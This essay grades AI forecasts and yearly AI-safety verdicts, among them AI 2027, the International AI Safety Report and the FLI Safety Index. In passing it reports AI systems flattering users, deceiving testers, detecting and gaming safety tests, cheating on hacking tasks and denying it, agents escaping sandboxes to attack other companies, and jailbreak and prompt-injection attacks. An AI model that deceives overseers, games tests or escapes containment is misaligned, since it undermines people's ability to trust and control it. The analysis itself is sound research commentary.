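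Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's 2025 predictions in February 2026 and found that overall progress on the numerical ones was at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

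The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged. They grouped the 15 predictions by topic first, because seven of them were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders also had to choose which version of their forecast to use for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph they originally published, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace on a corrected version. An outsider might reasonably insist on the original graph, since readers saw that one.

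The pace can also be used to move the scenario's later dates:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario's date − April 2025) ÷ pace

January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project set both dates later still, at mid-2028 and mid-2030, because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

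The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for the takeoff, but their median dates were later, so a pace of 65% doesn't mean they were overconfident. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, describes the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario", and adds that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication. Reaching the same point in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027 implies a pace of about 69%, so actual progress was close to what Kokotajlo, the lead writer, expected.

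In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from the graders dropping older predictions from the list, including the mid-2025 test scores that had been far behind. Todd still ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

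Then the error changed direction. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded from METR's report that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, which was less than three months old, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. They all now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

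The new estimate is much less certain than the headline suggests. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI alone would be between about 1.2 and 2.1. Still, in February, AI's effect on research was one of the measures furthest behind, partly because the graders had lowered their estimate of its effect at the start of the scenario. The reversal since then shows that a single pace figure from the first year was of little use for predicting the rest of the scenario.

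### The scenario's safety claims

Most of the safety claims that can be graded concern late 2025 and an OpenBrain model called Agent-1. The AI Futures Project includes all of them in its February review but comments on only some. The last column gives a stricter grade.

| Claim | Already true in April 2025? | Published comment | Stricter grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models often flatter people | Yes | None | Hit, but easy |
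| Models hide failures in a few rigged demonstrations | Largely | None | Hit, but easy |
| Interpretability can't settle whether a model's honesty is deep | Yes | None | Hit, but easy |
| Models could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons | Disputed | "On track" | Partial |
| Models are good at hacking | Partly | Very strong with people, unclear alone | Hit |
| No incident in ordinary use is as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 | Not yet known | One possible counterexample | Miss |

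**Flattery.** The scenario describes a model that tells researchers what they want to hear. *AI in 2025*, a review from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that in controlled tests in 2023, models changed their answers to agree with whatever view a user stated. In 2025 this became a problem on a much larger scale, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its model. The scenario was right about the tendency, but the most visible consequences were for ordinary users.

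**Hidden failures.** Researchers had already gotten models to deceive in contrived tests before the scenario came out, so this claim too was mostly a prediction that a known problem would persist. It is also hard to disprove, because a determined researcher can nearly always find a few situations in which a model lies.

**Interpretability.** In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team wonders whether its model is committed to honesty or has only learned to be honest about what the company checks. Nobody can tell without better ways of looking inside the model. This was true in April 2025 and still true at the end of 2026, when Anthropic's target of reliably detecting most problems remained open. As a forecast, it matches the no-change baseline. It is more useful as a verdict, because it explains why good behaviour in tests would not prove that a model was safe.

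**Biology.** The project's evidence was that OpenAI had raised its rating of biological risk to high and Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards. Both decisions were precautionary, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no large benefit for novices. But the scenario is about *designing* weapons, and AI helped novices far more with computer-based work than with practical work. A grade of "partial" seems fair.

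The claim about hacking was the most informative of the correct ones. Within months of publication, a state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's model to carry out most of an espionage campaign, which reduced doubt about what AI could do with little human help.

### MechaHitler and the footnote

The claim about incidents is the easiest to prove wrong, because a single event would be enough. According to the scenario, AI systems in real use no longer do anything as extreme as in the cases of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die or the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney.

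In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler in public posts and called itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* attributes the episode to instructions that xAI had added to Grok and links to a letter from members of Congress demanding an explanation.

The AI Futures Project calls this a potential counterexample but leaves the grade undecided. A footnote in the scenario limits the claim to incidents that do not seem to result from users "prompting or otherwise encouraging" the AI. In Grok's case, the graders found both user prompting and autonomous behaviour.

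The footnote is a reasonable safeguard against people who trick a chatbot into saying something shocking and post a screenshot. But it does not clearly cover Grok, because it excludes behavior encouraged by users, and Grok's added instructions came from the developer. It also fits one of the scenario's own examples badly. Sydney's most famous outburst, its declaration of love to a *New York Times* reporter, came after he had asked about its hidden "shadow self". If some encouragement from users disqualifies Grok, it should probably disqualify Sydney too.

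A miss is therefore the better grade. The review also omits the August 2025 lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged part in a teenager's suicide. No court had tested the allegation, but if true, the case was at least as extreme as an insult from Gemini.

The AI Futures Project concedes two more misses among the scenario's claims for 2026. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for chips, which hasn't happened as far as outsiders know. OpenBrain is also secure by then against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. The graders think Anthropic and OpenAI don't meet that standard, because they aren't secure against their own AI agents, though the grade might be better if it covered only the protection of model weights. The largest error was about how prominent AI would become as a public issue, but the graders wonder whether they chose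 a poor measure.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an outside project, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 are only beginning to show or not yet testable. Its author, who works on AI adoption, combines the first three groups for a score of 51%. Counting only confirmed predictions gives 26%, while counting all three groups but excluding the 22 without a clear status gives 87%.

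The tracker's author sees a pattern of risks arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, about a year before an OpenBrain model does so in the story. This early arrival is important, although Epoch AI was unsure how much the model had improved at finding flaws in practice. The pattern may come partly from the grading, because a test score of 74.5% clearly falls short of a predicted 85%, while a prediction of growing ties between the military and AI labs can be graded "on track" under many different circumstances.

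### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Kokotajlo had tried the same method before ChatGPT existed. In *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it was true, wrote a history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. He expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story.

*Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the first three years. Its printed totals don't quite match its yearly figures, which add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. That is a strict rate of 54%, or 67% with half credit for partly right claims. The strict rate fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year builds on earlier guesses. The grader also scored each claim's difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). He thought technical claims had done better than claims about society, which include most of the safety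 claims.

The story's largest social prediction was about propaganda. Governments and campaigns use language models to produce political content, and train the models on whether readers change their minds. By 2026 the internet has split into separate territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, including a conservative Christian one with its own email and payment systems. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". Musk's purchase of Twitter and the creation of Truth Social are partly consistent with the prediction, but people with opposing politics still share the largest networks, and AI did not cause the split that did occur.

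He also said that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone realising. That may be true, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, but giving him credit for it would be too generous, and he didn't ask for any. After the interview, campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms. This supports his claim that campaigns would adopt the technology, but not his claim about its effects.

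Kokotajlo's prediction about regulation has held up better. He expected a patchwork of badly enforced rules against AI propaganda, which might cover advertisers but not political campaigns, or the reverse. American rules on AI in political ads do vary by state. The prediction was fairly safe because American states often legislate separately, but in 2021 few people were asking how AI propaganda would be regulated.

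In the story, alignment researchers in 2025 build traps in which an AI could gain by betraying people. Some models press a "kill all humans" button. Nobody is very shocked, because in other contrived situations the same models refuse to press it, or say that Islam is true. Researchers did run many such tests in 2025 and argued about what the results meant, so this prediction was clearly right, and it was specific for an essay written four years earlier. Kokotajlo has since tried part of his own example and, after a lot of coaxing, mostly got ChatGPT to say that Islam is true.

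A related claim for 2024 was that AIs would not deceive people cleverly enough to serve as an obvious warning. This was probably right about ordinary use, but by the end of that year researchers had reported models deceiving their testers in experiments, earlier than in the story.

Kokotajlo stopped the published story at 2026 because he found the next part hard to write. He explained in a later note that his unfinished draft for 2027 ended with AI taking over, and that many readers who found the story plausible had not noticed where it was heading. A good score on 2022 to 2026 is therefore some evidence of his good judgement, but it doesn't test the claim that mattered most to him. He makes a similar point about AI 2027, which covers fewer years than the essay but more technological change.

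### Yearly records from both sides

Ajeya Cotra of METR keeps one of the more useful individual records because she gives probabilities and publishes the results. She answered the AI Digest survey for 2025 and reviewed her forecasts on Planned Obsolescence. She judges that she was somewhat too optimistic about test scores, did "fine" on OpenAI's risk ratings, and expected public concern to rise more than it did. Her worst error was on revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion and which came to about $30.5 billion. She points out that this pattern is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical use.

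Her ten tasks for 2026 show how hard it is to judge forecasts before their deadline. She reports on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that by 13 August AI had clearly managed two of the five tasks she had given about an 80% chance: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, a simple visual novel. Of the five tasks she had given a 20% chance, it had managed at most one, the mathematics paper. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

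The count alone doesn't support her conclusion. If the chance is the same every day, a task with an 80% chance of being completed between mid-January and the end of December has about a 63% chance of being completed by mid-August, and a 20% task has about a 13% chance. Her forecasts therefore implied 3.1 successes among the easier tasks and 0.6 among the harder ones by that date, which is almost exactly what happened. Her conclusion may still be right, because some successes came by a comfortable margin and AI progress tends to speed up during a year, but it rests on her impression of the margins.

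Two AI models, Fable and Sol, also helped Cotra with the scoring. They gave different answers on whether AI could already organise a child's birthday party, and Fable at first marked a video task as achieved, although the best examples it could find were simple scenes such as fish swimming. Fable was also one of the systems being assessed, since it had finished one of the Pokémon games. Cotra overruled Fable on both points.

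Her forecasts about safety are much harder to test. She gave a 0.5% chance that AI would escape human control in 2026 so completely that even the US military couldn't stop it, and a 10% chance that a leading lab could replace all its technical staff with AI and lose less than a quarter of its speed. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July came nowhere near meeting the first condition. If neither event happens by the end of the year, her record will look good, but so will the record of anyone who said both were impossible.

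Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, publishes yearly predictions. He expected that in 2025 the United States would still have very little regulation to protect consumers from generative AI. He was right, but assuming no change would have given the same answer. He has done worse on capability. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Fourteen months later OpenAI published its AI-produced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. This is a single remark from a review of underestimates, so it can't represent Marcus's whole record, but it suggests caution about his judgements of what AI won't be able to do. Those judgements matter for safety when the ability is dangerous.

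The roboticist Rodney Brooks has graded his own predictions for longer. At the start of 2018 he published dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he reviews them every January. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction can fail only if the event happens before that year, so every year without the event looks like a success, even if it comes decades after the predicted date.

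Few of Brooks's predictions concern AI safety, but the argument over his grades is relevant. In an online discussion of *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, which was largely about what should count as self-driving, one reader accused him of "rules lawyering" and said the original predictions had been clear. Another thought it was really hard to predict well without such lawyering. These anonymous comments are weak evidence about who was right, but they show that a long public record can leave readers unconvinced when the predictor also decides what the predictions meant.

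### When two graders disagree

People who grade themselves aren't always lenient. Kokotajlo predicted in a 2021 essay that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* calls this one of his most impressive predictions. When Collier told him a year later that companies had trained some bigger models, Kokotajlo agreed that the prediction had failed. The outside grader behind the earlier evaluation had spent about an hour on all 35 claims and relied mostly on intuition, so Kokotajlo's harsher grade is probably the better one, though "substantially" is vague enough to support either.

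*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment from that autumn, found that every prediction the AI 2027 scenario made for August had essentially come true by the end of September. But the scenario also predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. The scenario's own writers counted that as a clear shortfall.

Admitting mistakes makes a forecaster more credible, so harsh grades can also serve the grader's interests. The larger problem is that self-graders control every step of the grading. The AI Futures Project chose which sentences of its scenario to comment on, how to average the numbers, which graph to use and which old predictions to drop. The project disclosed most of these choices and each was defensible, but together they could move the result from about 65% to 84%.

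Outside grades are only a partial check, because the graders often aren't independent. The 2025 evaluation's grader changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo and colleagues then cited the evaluation as evidence that his earlier predictions had held up. *AI 2027 Tracker* uses the AI Futures Project's grades as a reference point. Grades would be a better test if someone with no connection to the forecasters extracted the claims and set the criteria as soon as a scenario came out, before anyone knew which claims would turn out wrong.

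## Yearly verdicts on the state of AI safety

Many of the most quoted statements about AI safety are verdicts on the present, such as "safeguards are unreliable". Unlike the events in a scenario, these verdicts have no date by which they can be checked. A grader can test one by restating it as a claim that the next year's evidence could contradict, and then looking at that evidence. For example, "safeguards are unreliable" becomes "a year from now, people with moderate skill will still get past the safeguards of the best models".

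Even if the restated claim turns out to be false, the original verdict may have been accurate when it was published, because a description of 2024 can be correct without holding in 2025. But officials read yearly reports to decide what to do next, so it matters how long a verdict stays true.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it. About 30 countries and several international bodies nominated the panel that advises its writers. Its three main editions so far are the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

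| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Attackers can usually weaken them with low to moderate effort | Much the same | Attacks succeed less often, but still at a fairly high rate |
| Testing before release | Often misses hazards | The same | Harder than before, because models recognise tests and exploit loopholes |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the abilities to cause it | The same, with modest advances towards those abilities | The same, with early signs in laboratories |
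| Hacking | No substantial evidence that AI can automate sophisticated tasks | Some systems find and exploit flaws on their own | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real operations |
| Biological weapons | No strong evidence that current systems help | One system's plans sometimes beat those of experts with internet access | Several developers can't rule out meaningful help to novices |

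The verdict on safeguards has held up. In June 2026, four months after the latest edition, a reported jailbreak led the US government to order restrictions on Anthropic's newest models. But attackers probably need more effort now. Bengio and colleagues list tricks that once worked, such as writing a request in Morse code or Swahili, and note that many leading models now resist most of them.

They also show developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025. This is real progress, but it helps less against a persistent attacker. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

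1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better safeguards cut q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 20% to 7%. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls from 89% to 52%, but someone who tries fifty times still has a 97% chance. The same improvement would help much more in a system that blocks users after a few suspicious requests, because they would get fewer attempts.

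The 2024 verdict on hacking became outdated much faster. Eight months later, the next edition described AI systems that could find and exploit some flaws unaided, and in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign that its model had mostly carried out. The original wording was careful and probably correct, since it concerned the evidence available in May 2024. But a company that took it to mean automated attacks were far off would have been proved wrong in about 18 months.

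A similar "no strong evidence" verdict on biology has held up better. The 2025 laboratory trial found no large benefit for novices, though AI helped them a lot with computer-based tasks. The 2026 wording is stronger partly because developers added safeguards as a precaution.

The 2026 edition defines **loss of control** as AI operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues thought current systems were incapable of this, partly because long autonomous work was "not yet feasible". Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. The restated claim is that, in the following year, no AI agent will carry out a long operation against its developer's wishes.

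That claim held for five months, until OpenAI's agents spent five days attacking Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, the report's chair told diplomats about agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*).

The attack wasn't a loss of control by the report's definition, so the main verdict still holds. Each agent may also have worked for only a short time. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, write that the agents had been communicating and collaborating. A group can keep an operation going even if each member often fails, so the limits of individual agents would have been the wrong reason for an official to feel reassured.

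The 2026 edition also describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment, as an effective way to limit the harm it can do. This is true when the sandbox contains the agent, but the events of July showed that leading labs couldn't assume it would. An estimate of how often sandboxes fail would have made the verdict more useful.

The verdict on testing stayed the same in January 2025 and became more serious in February 2026, and later evidence supports the change. In 2024 and 2025 the main complaint was that tests cover only some situations and differ from real use. By 2026 there was also the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI has since said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Relying less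 on tests before release and more on monitoring afterwards was a reasonable response to the February verdict.

A yearly report can also be out of date by the time people read it. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced results for its o3 model, including one on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to keep the new abilities in mind. The 2026 edition said that agents could reliably complete software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By May, METR's estimate for the best model was just over three hours.

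### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of the whole field. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area from A to F against absolute standards, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

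The Future of Life Institute has published four editions. The 2024 grades below come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the later grades come from the institute. The table leaves out the July 2025 edition.

| Company | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
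| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | D+ or lower | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small differences in score can change a company's letter grade. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and xAI was 0.05 short of a D−. With only seven graders, one of them being slightly more generous could have closed either gap. Meta's rise from an F to a D+ is harder to explain this way.

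If the ranking measures safety, companies with lower grades should have worse incidents in the following year, but the record is mixed. xAI had a grade of D+ or lower when its chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. But Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade in December 2025, and by August 2026 agents from both were known to have broken into other companies' systems from supposedly secure internal environments, as Hiscott and colleagues report.

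This doesn't prove the ranking should be reversed. An agent needs a lot of skill to break into another company, so the labs with the best models are the most likely to have this kind of accident. They may also be more likely to notice one and admit to it. A fairer test would compare companies whose models have similar abilities, but too few such companies exist.

The Index did better in its detailed advice than in its overall grade. Based on evidence from before the attack on Hugging Face, it recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use "rather than after". The agents in that attack were in a test rather than in general use at the company, so the advice only partly described what went wrong. Still, it correctly drew attention to the risks of using models internally, which the overall grade did not.

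It is hard to tell whether bad grades lead companies to improve. Meta failed in 2024, then published a safety framework and received a higher grade. But it had already promised a framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months before the first Index. The Future of Life Institute also notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching when several companies published fuller frameworks. DeepSeek fell from a D to an F, so a low grade evidently doesn't make every company improve. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that the top four companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

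Critics can object, with some justification, that a company earns marks for publishing documents whether or not its models are safe. "Information sharing" has 10 of the 37 indicators, more than any other area, and Anthropic got its best score there. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

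A rough check is to convert the published letter grades to numbers and average the six areas equally. Anthropic then scores 2.55, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.95 and Meta 1.05. Leaving out information sharing lowers the averages to 2.40, 1.98, 1.80 and 1.00 but doesn't change the order, so that area alone doesn't explain the ranking. However, graders also rely on published documents to judge a company's risk assessments, safety framework and governance, so more open companies still have an advantage.

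The "current harms" grade probably best reflects how models behave. Anthropic still comes first there, with a B−. Meta ranks fourth overall but gets a D− in this area, below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both get a C−. Someone choosing a model for a public service might therefore do better to use this grade than the overall one.

Rewarding openness is reasonable, because outsiders can't tell a secret safeguard from one that doesn't exist, and publication lets other people find mistakes. But it means the Index's grade mainly measures how well outsiders can hold a company to account, which may be why the grade didn't predict the July attacks.

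Companies score worst on the Index in "existential safety", meaning their plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reported that companies got Ds and Fs in December 2025. In July 2026, the best grade was a D+ and six of the nine companies failed. One year's events can't show whether those grades were fair, because the danger they concern hasn't arrived.

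### Reviews of alignment research

Other reviewers have judged the research itself. From 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks published a yearly review on the LessWrong and Effective Altruism forums, where many alignment researchers discuss their work. The reviews compared what each organisation had produced with what it had spent, to help donors decide which to fund.

One reader recommended *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* as an overview of papers from just two groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In another early review, Larks called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a "long-shot bet" that its view of the situation was correct, but "basically irreplaceable" if it was. Larks also praised the much smaller Global Catastrophic Risk Institute for how much it produced on its budget.

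The bet on the institute's research doesn't seem to have succeeded. In 2024 the institute shifted its focus from technical work to policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. The Future of Humanity Institute closed the same year. But Larks had described the odds as long, so the outcome doesn't make the verdict mistaken. It also doesn't show that the institute was wrong about the danger.

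A donor who relied on the ratio of papers to budgets could also have misjudged which research mattered. By the mid-2020s, much of the influential work came from frontier labs, which didn't need donations, and productivity is weak evidence of whether a line of research will make any AI system safer.

Later overviews sorted the field by research direction. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, from 2022, lists about ten people on one project to measure whether models tell the truth, four to six on how training gives a model its values, and two on a mathematical theory of agents. Gavin's *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* began a new series in 2023. Unlike Larks's later reviews, it wasn't mainly meant to direct donations. It estimates how many people work on each direction, so readers can at least see which have grown or shrunk.

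In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team tested weak-to-strong generalisation, which uses weak models to supervise stronger ones. Two years later, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that 2 to 20 people were working on it. Even 20 is a small number for a method that was once part of a leading lab's plan, but the estimate spans a tenfold range and may miss unpublished work inside companies.

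Interpretability research has changed direction. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* has an entry for researchers who use simple tools on particular problems, such as detecting a hidden goal, "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering". People who had thought interpretability promising because it would one day explain a whole model should have become less confident, while those who only wanted better warning signs could be more hopeful. In February 2026, however, Bengio and colleagues still didn't consider these methods known to be competitive with other ways of evaluating models.

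These reviews need checking too. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* found that three works listed for the commenter's own organisation had working links but invented titles, and that a listed critique didn't exist. An AI model that had helped compile the entry probably caused the errors. They don't directly affect the staff estimates, but they suggest that nobody checked every entry.

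### Whether safety always lags behind

In July 2026, a UN scientific panel released its first report. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Similar statements accompany most yearly assessments of AI safety.

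The people making these verdicts overlap considerably. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Stuart Russell is a senior adviser to that report and one of the seven graders of the Index. Yi Zeng, another grader, sat on the report's advisory panel in 2024, and two other graders belong to Mila, the research institute in Quebec where Bengio works. They are well qualified, but their agreement shouldn't count as several independent opinions.

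A repeated verdict is informative only if it would have been different under different conditions. Suppose a panel says safety is falling behind in 95% of the years when it is, and in 90% of the years when it is catching up. A reader who thought there was a 50% chance that safety was falling behind should raise that estimate to only about 51% after hearing the verdict.

There is some evidence that the general verdict is this insensitive. During 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, several added safeguards to new models, and attacks on models succeeded less often, but the overall message stayed the same. The dangers may have grown faster. When the 2026 edition came out, Bengio said in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the new evidence included models that deceived people and recognised when they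 were being tested. If so, the general verdict adds little to that evidence.

A grader can test "lags behind" only after choosing what to compare, and money is one option. According to the State of AI Report, eleven American safety organisations would spend a total of $133 million in 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI alone was taking in about that much every two and a half days. The combined revenue of the leading labs then more than tripled by July 2026, so the eleven organisations would have to spend over $400 million a year to keep the same proportion.

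The total is good evidence that outside groups have few resources for checking the labs, but weaker evidence about safety work in general, because it leaves out the labs' own safety teams, universities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Even a large budget wouldn't guarantee results.

Another option is to compare how often AI misbehaves with how much people let it do. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. Suppose that agents misbehave half as often per hour of work as they did a year earlier, and that customers give them the longest tasks they can complete. Incidents per task would still rise by about 64%, because the tasks would be 3.3 times as long. A lab could then truthfully announce that its models were twice as safe while these customers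 saw more incidents per task. The real rate of improvement is unknown, but the rate of misbehavior per hour would have to halve in less than seven months for the risk per task to fall.

Direct measurements from 2026 are mixed. Fewer attacks get past safeguards, at least in the figures up to August 2025. But *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked. This contradicts any claim that labs had solved the problem, but it doesn't show whether cheating is becoming rarer, because a model that cheats once in a thousand tasks is counted the same as one that cheats in half of them. To show a trend, the institute would have to repeat the same test and publish the rate for each model.

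The institute has come closer to this with monitoring. In May 2026, its researchers described how people's ability to oversee AI agents was likely to erode. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents were weakening, some faster than expected. The institute was checking its own forecast, but the forecast could have turned out wrong within seven months, unlike most verdicts that safety lags behind.
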